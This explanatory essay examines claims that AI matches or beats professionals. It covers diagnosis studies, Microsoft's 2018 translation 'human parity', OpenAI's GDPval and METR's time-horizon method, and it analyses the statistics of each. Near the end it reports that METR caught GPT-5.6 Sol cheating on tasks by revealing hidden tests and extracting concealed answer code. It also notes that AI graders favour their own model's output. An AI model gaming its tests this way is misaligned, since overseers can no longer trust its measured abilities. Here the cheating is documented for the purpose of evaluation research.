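| 2026, journal cases, with references | 83.2% and 36.1% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 47 points |
| 2026, emergency cases, with references | 80.3% and 46.8% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 33.5 points |

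If the doctors with and without references were otherwise alike, looking things up raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, or a factor of 1.6. The critics were therefore right that banning references had inflated the multiple, since access to them alone cut it from nearly four to just over two. But references closed only about a quarter of the gap in percentage points, so the ban doesn't explain most of the 2025 result.

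The multiple is smaller again on the emergency cases, partly because doctors scored 46.8% on them, so even a perfect score would be only about 2.1 times theirs. But the odds ratio has no such limit, and it also falls by about half, from 8.8 to 4.6, which suggests that the system's advantage really was smaller on these cases. Mistakes in the reference diagnoses may account for part of the fall. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records contain errors at a similar rate, even a perfect diagnostician might score only in the eighties.

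These emergency patients were all ill enough to be admitted to hospital. A test of false alarms would also have to include people the doctors sent home.

The comparison still left out specialists and medical teams, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The article also reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases. MAI-DxO added about four points and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 per case, but did not significantly improve results on the emergency cases. MAI-DxO made a bigger difference with the newer GPT-5.5, raising its score on the journal cases from 72% to almost 87%, according to Inc. Russia. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. "Microsoft's system beats doctors" is therefore true of the whole configuration, but with the strongest models, most of the performance comes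 from the model, which Microsoft did not build.

### From case files to patients

Every score so far comes from written cases, in which the test-taker can get any test result immediately and no patient forgets a symptom. Tu and colleagues (2025) tested Google's medical system AMIE in a setting closer to a real consultation. AMIE and 20 primary care physicians each held text chats with actors playing patients, in 159 scenarios. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the physicians. AMIE was therefore 1.2 times as accurate under conditions more like the doctors' normal work, although they weren't used to consulting by text.

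Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested o1-preview, a model OpenAI had released in 2024, on the records of real emergency patients. The model did not treat any of them. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026, and Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, and Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) both reported that the model had outperformed doctors. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, the model named the right diagnosis or a very close one for about two-thirds of the patients, against roughly half for two experienced physicians. The model was therefore still more accurate on patients whom no journal editor had selected, but only by a ratio of about 1.3.

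In October 2026 Google and Beth Israel published a study in *The Lancet* that tested AMIE during real urgent-care visits, with doctors watching the conversations live. Microsoft plans its own study at Beth Israel. Patients will get their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO, so researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

These studies compare a system with doctors, but a hospital thinking of buying one usually wants to know how its doctors would do with it. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, studied this in 2025 across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians worked as usual, while others had a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors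 and 13% fewer treatment errors.

By the same calculation, MAI-DxO made 82% fewer errors than the doctors in Microsoft's first test. The Nairobi figure is so much lower partly because the clinicians there made the final decisions and could ignore a warning, and partly because the tool could catch only mistakes that showed up in their notes. Most clinics that adopt AI will probably use it similarly, so the 16% figure is the more useful forecast for them.

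## Parity with professionals: translation in 2018 and office work in 2025 and 2026

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their program translated Chinese news into English as well as people did, which they called "human parity". This sounds more modest than the company's claim seven years later that its diagnostic system was four times as accurate as doctors, and it doesn't require a scale on which one translator can be four times as good as another. But parity is hard to prove, because no amount of data can show that two averages are exactly equal. Researchers can only show that the averages differ by less than some amount, which they have to specify.

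### "No significant difference"

Hassan and colleagues asked bilingual people to score translated sentences from 0 to 100, and defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the program's scores and those of human translations. The program's average score was very close to that of translations Microsoft had commissioned from professionals, and the difference was not significant.

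A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. A non-significant result can mean that two translators are about equally good, or that the study was too small to detect a difference. Microsoft's definition counts both as parity, so a company could reach parity by collecting fewer ratings.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose a margin Δ, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two tests, one to rule out that the machine is worse by Δ or more, and one to rule out that it is better by Δ or more. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed if this whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ:

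> d ± 1.645 × s × √(2/n)

Here d is the observed difference between the averages, s is the standard deviation of the ratings, and n is the number of ratings on each side. In the four invented studies below, s is 25 points and the margin is 3.

| Ratings per side | Machine minus human | Interval | Parity by Microsoft's definition? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | −9.8 to 1.8 | Yes | Not shown |
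| 1,000 | −4 | −5.8 to −2.2 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 0 | −1.8 to 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | −1 | −1.6 to −0.4 | No | Yes |

In the first study, the machine reaches parity even though it scores four points lower than the human translators, and it loses parity once the researchers collect ten times as many ratings. In the last study, the difference between the machine and the human translators is statistically significant, with the machine worse, but too small to matter.

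A company that claims only "at least as good as" needs just the first of the two tests, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. Either way, the researchers have to justify the margin, for example by the usual gap between two professional translators, and choose it before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick a margin that the results already meet.

The researchers who overturned Microsoft's result changed the raters and the texts. Sample size was not the main problem, since Microsoft had collected well over a thousand ratings for each set of translations.

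### Whole articles and original Chinese

Later in 2018, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed Microsoft's output and the human translations to professional translators, who judged which conveyed the meaning better. The translators saw either single sentences, as Microsoft's raters had, or whole articles.

| What the translators saw | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
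|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The machine's lead on single sentences was not significant, but the humans' lead on whole articles was. A program that translates each sentence separately can give the same company two different names in one article, or get wrong whom "she" refers to. Readers may notice such errors only when they also see the previous sentence. When asked which version read better as English, the professionals preferred the human translations for both single sentences and whole articles.

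Antonio Toral and colleagues found another problem with the test that year. About half of its Chinese sentences had been translated from English articles, so Microsoft's program was translating them back. Translated prose tends to be simpler and more conventional than original prose, which makes it easier to translate. On text originally written in Chinese, raters scored the human translations higher than the program's. Professional translators saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than other raters did.

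Microsoft could fairly answer that it had used the field's standard test, that scoring single sentences was normal practice, and that it had claimed parity only for translating Chinese news into English. It also published its translations so others could check them. Its result was accurate for isolated sentences, half of them originally written in English, when non-professionals judged the translations. But most people who heard "human parity" would have thought of a translator working on an article.

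### OpenAI's test of office work

In September 2025 OpenAI tried to measure parity across a large part of the economy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. These occupations pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. They include lawyers, accountants, nurses, editors and real estate agents.

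Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with files, and the product the professional made in response. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide to reserving the club's guest houses. In another, a touring band's sound technician has to draw a plan of the stage showing every microphone and speaker. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI published the prompts and files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation.

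For those 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation received the request with two or more unlabelled products and ranked the products. Each comparison took them more than an hour. Every model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model.

This design avoids the main faults of the translation study. The graders are professionals who see whole documents, and the tasks come from real work. The models are also compared with a demanding reference group. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and each expert it accepted wrote both the task and the human version of the work, so they knew exactly what the request meant.

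The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who had read a few dozen of these files could probably guess which came from a machine.

The main result is the share of comparisons in which the model's product was better than the professional's ("wins") or as good ("ties"):

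| Published | Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, made the best model in the first round, which is some evidence that OpenAI had not designed the test to favour itself. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) discusses the December figure, and the April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). Small differences among them mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder work, scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary GPT-5.5.

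### Where parity lies when graders can call a tie

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) described the best models in the first results as "already approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts". The top score was 47.6%, so "approaching" seems to mean 2.4 points short of parity at 50%. A later poster, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), calls 50% the "parity line" and puts the top model at roughly 74%.

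But 50% is parity only if nobody ever calls a tie. Suppose two equally good accountants compete, and graders call a tie in a share t of cases. Each accountant wins half of the rest, or (1 − t)/2. The share of wins or ties for each is therefore

> (1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

If graders call a tie 20% of the time, both accountants score 60%, and a naive reader would take either score to mean that accountant is the better one.

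| Share of ties | Wins only | Ties count as half a win | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

The last three columns all describe two equally good workers, but only the method that counts a tie as half a win always puts them at 50%. Epoch AI reports GDPval results both as wins alone and as wins plus ties, and its default chart uses wins alone, so the same model can appear below parity on one chart and above it on another. Arora calls 70.9% a "win rate", although the figure includes ties.

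In the 2018 translation data, the machine won 37% of comparisons on whole articles and tied 11%. GDPval's statistic adds wins and ties, so the machine would score 48%, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.1. The human translators would score 63%, and their lead was statistically significant.

"Approaching" was a generous description of Claude Opus 4.1's results. It lost 52.4% of its comparisons with the professionals and won at most 47.6%, so it was behind them whatever the share of ties. If graders called a tie 20% of the time, it won only 27.6% and lost nearly twice as often as it won.

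GPT-5.5 reaches parity even if that means winning at least as many comparisons as it loses. The professionals' work won only 15.1% of comparisons against it, so the two would have been level only if graders had called about 70% of comparisons ties. If 20% were ties, the model would have won about 65%, more than four times as often as it lost. If the April figure comes from the same kind of graders as the first one, graders clearly preferred the model's work to that of experienced professionals on these tasks.

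### Who did the judging

Professionals judged the first round. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to predict which product an expert would prefer. To see how well it did, they scored each judgement as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two judges as

> agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are the two judges' scores for the same product. Two human experts agreed 71% of the time by this measure, and the automated grader agreed with a human expert 66% of the time. That sounds like a near match, but the measure gives a lot of credit for very little. A judge who called every comparison a tie would get half a point whenever the expert picked a side, and a full point whenever the expert also called a tie. If experts call a tie 20% of the time, this useless judge would score 60%. Measured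 from there, the automated grader is only about halfway to a human expert.

Experts agree on which product is better only 71% of the time, which also affects the main result. Leaving ties aside, suppose one product is better and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 71% when q is about 82%. A model whose work was better on every task would therefore win only about 82% of comparisons. Inconsistent grading pulls scores towards 50%, raising the score of a model that is behind and lowering the score of one that is ahead, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that 84.9% understates GPT-5.5's performance.

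The automated grader also agreed less well with experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that language models favour their own output. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks. OpenAI said in 2025 that the grader was not yet as reliable as experts and that the company did not use it to replace them. This suggests that experts also graded the later models, but OpenAI did not identify the graders when it published the 84.9%. If GPT-5's automated grader judged GPT-5.5 against human professionals, the result would be much weaker evidence.

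OpenAI then stopped publishing the comparison with professionals at its main launches. The July results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead uses GDPval-AA, a version of the test that the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs. The September results tables for GPT-6 Astra include neither version.

GDPval-AA uses the same 220 public tasks but pits models against each other and has other models judge them. In the current version, each comparison goes to one of three judges, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The results become Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

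> expected score of A against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points. The next two models had 1857 and 1856, and the margins of error were about 26 points either way, so the three were effectively tied. The scores are on an interval scale, which Artificial Analysis sets by fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over that model corresponds to an expected score of 82% against it under the usual Elo formula.

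GDPval-AA uses AI judges and now involves almost no people. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the version from June 2026 still placed the human experts' work at roughly 1000 points. GPT-5.5 had 1494 points on that version, which implies an expected score of about 94% against a professional. OpenAI's own results imply a score of at most 84.9%, and less if any comparisons were ties, because Elo counts a tie as half a win. The AI judges may rate the model's work higher than experts do, or Artificial Analysis' harness may have produced better work. The Elo method may also have widened the gap, because it can estimate a model's lead over people from its results against other models. GDPval-AA is probably useful for deciding which model to buy, but it is weaker evidence about parity with professionals than a comparison judged by professionals.

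### How much better, and how bad when it fails

A win rate measures how often graders preferred one product, so a slightly neater spreadsheet counts as much as one that avoids a ruinous mistake. Suppose graders prefer a program's tax returns to an accountant's in 85 cases out of 100 because the layout is clearer, but one of the program's 15 losing returns leaves out half the client's income. If the clearer layout saves the client ten minutes of reading each time, the 85 wins save about 14 hours in total, but the omission causes a serious problem with the tax office.

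Patwardhan and colleagues took the GPT-5 products that had lost to the professional's and asked other experts how bad they were.

| Rating of GPT-5's losing products | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Better than the human product after all | 23% |
| Usable, though the human product was stronger | about 48% |
| Unfit for use, without being dangerous | about 26% |
| Catastrophic, for example a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud | about 3% |

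GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to 18% of all its work was unfit for use, and nearly 2% would have been catastrophic. Most of its losses were therefore harmless, and the model looks worse than it should because the win rate doesn't show this. The win rate also doesn't show the catastrophic 2%, which could outweigh the rest in nursing or law. Nobody rated the professionals' work in this way, so we can't tell whether people make catastrophic mistakes less often. OpenAI published no such breakdown with GPT-5.5's score in April.

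The same study shows how quickly another impressive multiple can shrink. OpenAI announced that models could do GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts, and added that this left out human oversight. For GPT-5 the paper gives 90 times faster. A professional needed 404 minutes for the average public task and the model between four and five, but somebody also has to check the result, which took 109 minutes. If the checker rejects the model's work whenever the professional's would have been better, and then does the task from scratch, the expected time is

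> model time + checking time + (1 − w) × human time

where w is the model's win rate, 39% for GPT-5. That comes to about 360 minutes, so GPT-5 made the professional 1.12 times as fast. Putting GPT-5.5's 84.9% into the same formula, with everything else unchanged and ties counted as acceptable, gives about 2.3 times. Checking alone takes more than a quarter of the time the task would have taken, so even a model that never failed could not make the professional more than about 3.6 times as fast, unless people checked its work less carefully.

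### A task and a job

The five public tasks per occupation cover only part of any job. OpenAI counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its work, weighted by importance and frequency, could be done on a computer, and GDPval tests only the computer-based work. The occupations include registered nurses and supervisors of police detectives, but a model can win a comparison in nursing by writing a good care plan, without caring for a patient. The test also leaves out work that requires confidential data, specialised software, or talking to colleagues.

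The requests are also unusually clear. Experts rated 89% of the prompts as well specified, with everything the worker needs included at the start. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. In an office, finding out what the client wants can be a large part of the work. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach.

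In the first round, models won most often on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and less and less often as tasks got longer.

### Whether the client could use it

Clients want to know whether they can use the work they paid for, and they rarely choose between two unlabelled files. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test whether AI systems can produce work that clients would accept. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including architectural drawings, animated product videos and small computer games. The projects took a person almost 30 hours on average. Evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

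The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although it had scored about 39% in GDPval, published a month earlier. Anyone could have argued that AI was nowhere near professional work or that it was almost there, depending on which of GPT-5's scores they cited.

Both numbers can be right because the tests cover different work. A GDPval task usually ends in a document, slides or a spreadsheet, which language models are good at producing. Many freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, and the pieces have to fit together. Errors also accumulate in long projects. If a project has 20 parts and a system independently gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 12% of the time. At 95% per part it would finish 36% of projects, and at 99% it would finish 82%. A modest improvement on each part can therefore sharply increase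 the share of projects finished, so the 2.5% from 2025 is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

As with First Proof's mathematics problems, the human score is fixed in advance, because freelancers had already finished every project. Other freelancers given the same 240 projects would sometimes miss the deadline or misunderstand the brief.

More recent results come from Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI describes as a test of long-running professional workflows in 55 fields. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but 46.9% on this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 59.3% for Astra and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5.

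These scores depend on details that the tables leave out. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6 points in the text of its July announcement and 52.7% in the table below it. It listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 40.5% in July and at 48.7% in the Astra announcement, without explaining the change. That eight-point change is twice the gap between Astra and Claude Opus 5. Neither table gives a score for professionals, who might score 50% or 95% under the same rules, so Astra's 59.3% doesn't show whether it is better or worse than a professional.

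GPT-5.5's two scores come from different tasks, and a short, clearly described piece of office work is easier than a long workflow. If the scores came from the same tasks, they would be hard to reconcile, because a grader who prefers the model's file to a professional's usable one could presumably use the model's file too. Researchers could find out how much of the gap is due to the tasks by also asking GDPval's graders whether they would send each product, including the professionals', to the client as it is.

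## "Tasks that take a person sixteen hours": human time as the unit

GPT-5.5 did much better on GDPval's short office tasks than on the long workflows of Agents' Last Exam. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures AI systems by task length. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Claims that an AI system can do "tasks that take a person sixteen hours" are usually based on METR's chart of these horizons.

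Percentages on different benchmarks don't share a scale, and a benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Using human time as the unit let METR put GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of two seconds, on the same chart as o3, a 2025 model with a horizon of 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a METR employee, calls this the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, agree that it makes comparisons with people more meaningful, but note that the people METR timed are a very specific group and that hours of software work don't provide a single scale for all kinds of thinking.

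### How METR computes a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on tasks that a computer could score. The professionals had about five years' experience on average. The first set had 170 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, which takes eight hours, is to make a program that simulates stock trades run much faster.

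The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If three engineers finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes. If a fourth engineer gives up after three hours, the length is still 60 minutes.

An AI agent then tries every task several times with the same instructions and tools, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

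> log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task and t is the time the task takes a person. METR chooses h and β to fit the agent's results. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is close to the Rasch model, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate:

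> horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose two agents, Finch and Heron, both have a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, but β is 1 for Finch and 2 for Heron.

| Human time | Finch succeeds | Heron succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 6% |

For 80%, the bracket in the second formula is 1/4, so Finch's 80% horizon is 120 × 1/4, or 30 minutes. Heron's is 120 × 1/2, or 60 minutes. A chart of 50% horizons would show the two agents as equal, although Heron is more likely to succeed on any task shorter than two hours.

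A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. If repeated runs on a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the real share was 83%. So if an agent has failed at a task, its user can't count on a second attempt going better.

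### The values and their revisions

The first three rows of the table come from the figures METR (2026) published in January, and the other two from its later updates.

| Model | 50% horizon | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 95% interval from 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 95% interval from 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
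| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min without the tasks that METR has made public |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its program had penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 may be somewhat high.

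The choice of tasks made a bigger difference. In January METR had expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised or removed some old ones. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. This increased the ratio between their horizons from 16 to 59.

METR is more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In the January figures, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with 109 days when measured with the old tasks.

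### Whose hours they are

METR timed skilled people who were new to the work. It advises readers to treat a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and says someone who already knew the project would be faster.

Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and employees took to solve a few real problems in the group's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees, who maintained the code. One repair took an employee 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the employees'. If the same ratios held for a sixteen-hour task, a person who knew the project could finish it in about one to three hours. This estimate is rough because the ratios come from four short tasks.

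Another difficulty is that people often failed the tasks. On the largest group of tasks in the first version, they succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts, and METR used only those successes to set the task lengths. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest are the most likely to give up. Kwa and colleagues left failures out because many had causes that don't apply to models. Some people lacked the expertise for a particular task. The pay scheme also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up, so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

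Kwa and colleagues also applied the models' formula to the people, this time counting their failures. The people's 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum discussion, shows how unstable a direct comparison between models and people is. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. With METR's human data, that gives 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 35.9 minutes.

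METR's own definition avoids such swings because it uses the human attempts only to measure how long tasks take, not how often people succeed. A sixteen-hour horizon is therefore not a claim of parity with skilled people, because it doesn't show whether they would complete those same tasks more than half the time.

### The long end of the scale

In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five of them. Researchers estimated the others, sometimes with an expert's help. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared such estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time, so a task that METR lists at sixteen hours might well take a person four.

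In noisy data the largest values tend to be exaggerated, so METR's time estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high. One correction for this noise would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction of zero or as much as 60%. Ignoring failed attempts creates a bias in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

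Critics have also attacked the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. The topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without intending to. The post's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but got a horizon of only 59 minutes. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

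METR has since added tasks and tested whether the public ones inflate its results. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than about 10% when METR used only private tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. Even if they are, a few tasks accounted for nearly five hours of the model's twelve-hour horizon.

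Near the end of the range, better results can also shorten a model's estimated horizon. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve starts higher and drops more steeply, so it crosses 50% sooner. Among the models METR checked, only Claude Opus 4.6 had a much shorter horizon after this change, probably because it was closest to the limit of the test.

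*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, another forum post, criticizes METR's intervals for overlapping even for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users could easily tell apart. One of the method's developers answered similar criticism in a list of limitations that METR (2026) published in January, writing that comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest because both models faced the same tasks. The developer also conceded that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

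### Half the time, or four times in five

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objects that 50% is too low a bar, since an employee who failed half of all assignments would soon lose the job. METR also reports 80% horizons, which in the first study were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its headline 50% horizon of twelve hours.

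*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a possible explanation for such gaps. If an agent had a constant risk of failure for every minute a task takes a human, its 50% horizon would be a half-life, and its success rate would halve each time the task got longer by that amount. The 80% horizon would then be log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. The gaps METR found are larger, partly because models sometimes fail at very easy tasks.

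METR's main reply to demands for a higher success threshold is that the 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, so the trend doesn't depend on which one is used. METR could not measure a 99% horizon with its present tasks. According to the January list, that would take about 300 very different tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

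This answers the objection to the trend, but not the objection to how people use a single figure. According to the January list, work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot is indeed worth handing over only to a system that succeeds at least 98% of the time. But where a quick test shows whether a program runs, a system that succeeds half the time can save a lot of effort.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or 270 hours

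METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model included code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that detailed the expected answer.

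| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | far outside the range METR trusts |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, though both are for the same model and the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, would be more than five years of full-time work. But METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the 71-hour and 270-hour figures are both extrapolations.

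If METR counts cheating as failure, it measures how often the model does the work as instructed, which is what most employers would want to know. This may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for breaking the test. Leaving those runs out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

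METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR notes that the wording of a task and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats, so even the 11.3-hour estimate applies only to the configuration tested.

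### Software and everything else

Horizons differ between kinds of work. According to the January list, horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The list gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

In some fields, the time a task takes a person hardly predicts whether an AI will succeed at it, so there is no basis for using human time as a unit in those fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt with questions about videos, where the correlation between the two was low, and a later study with similar results across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On METR's software tasks, however, they found a strong correlation overall.

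Those software tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals, irreversible mistakes and surroundings that change while the agent works. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. But models improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half.

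Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart, and especially forecasts based on it, greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that models can do. Naam bases this on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and also says that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. METR has warned since its first paper that its tasks differ from real work, so Naam's evidence counts more against the forecasts than against the measurements.

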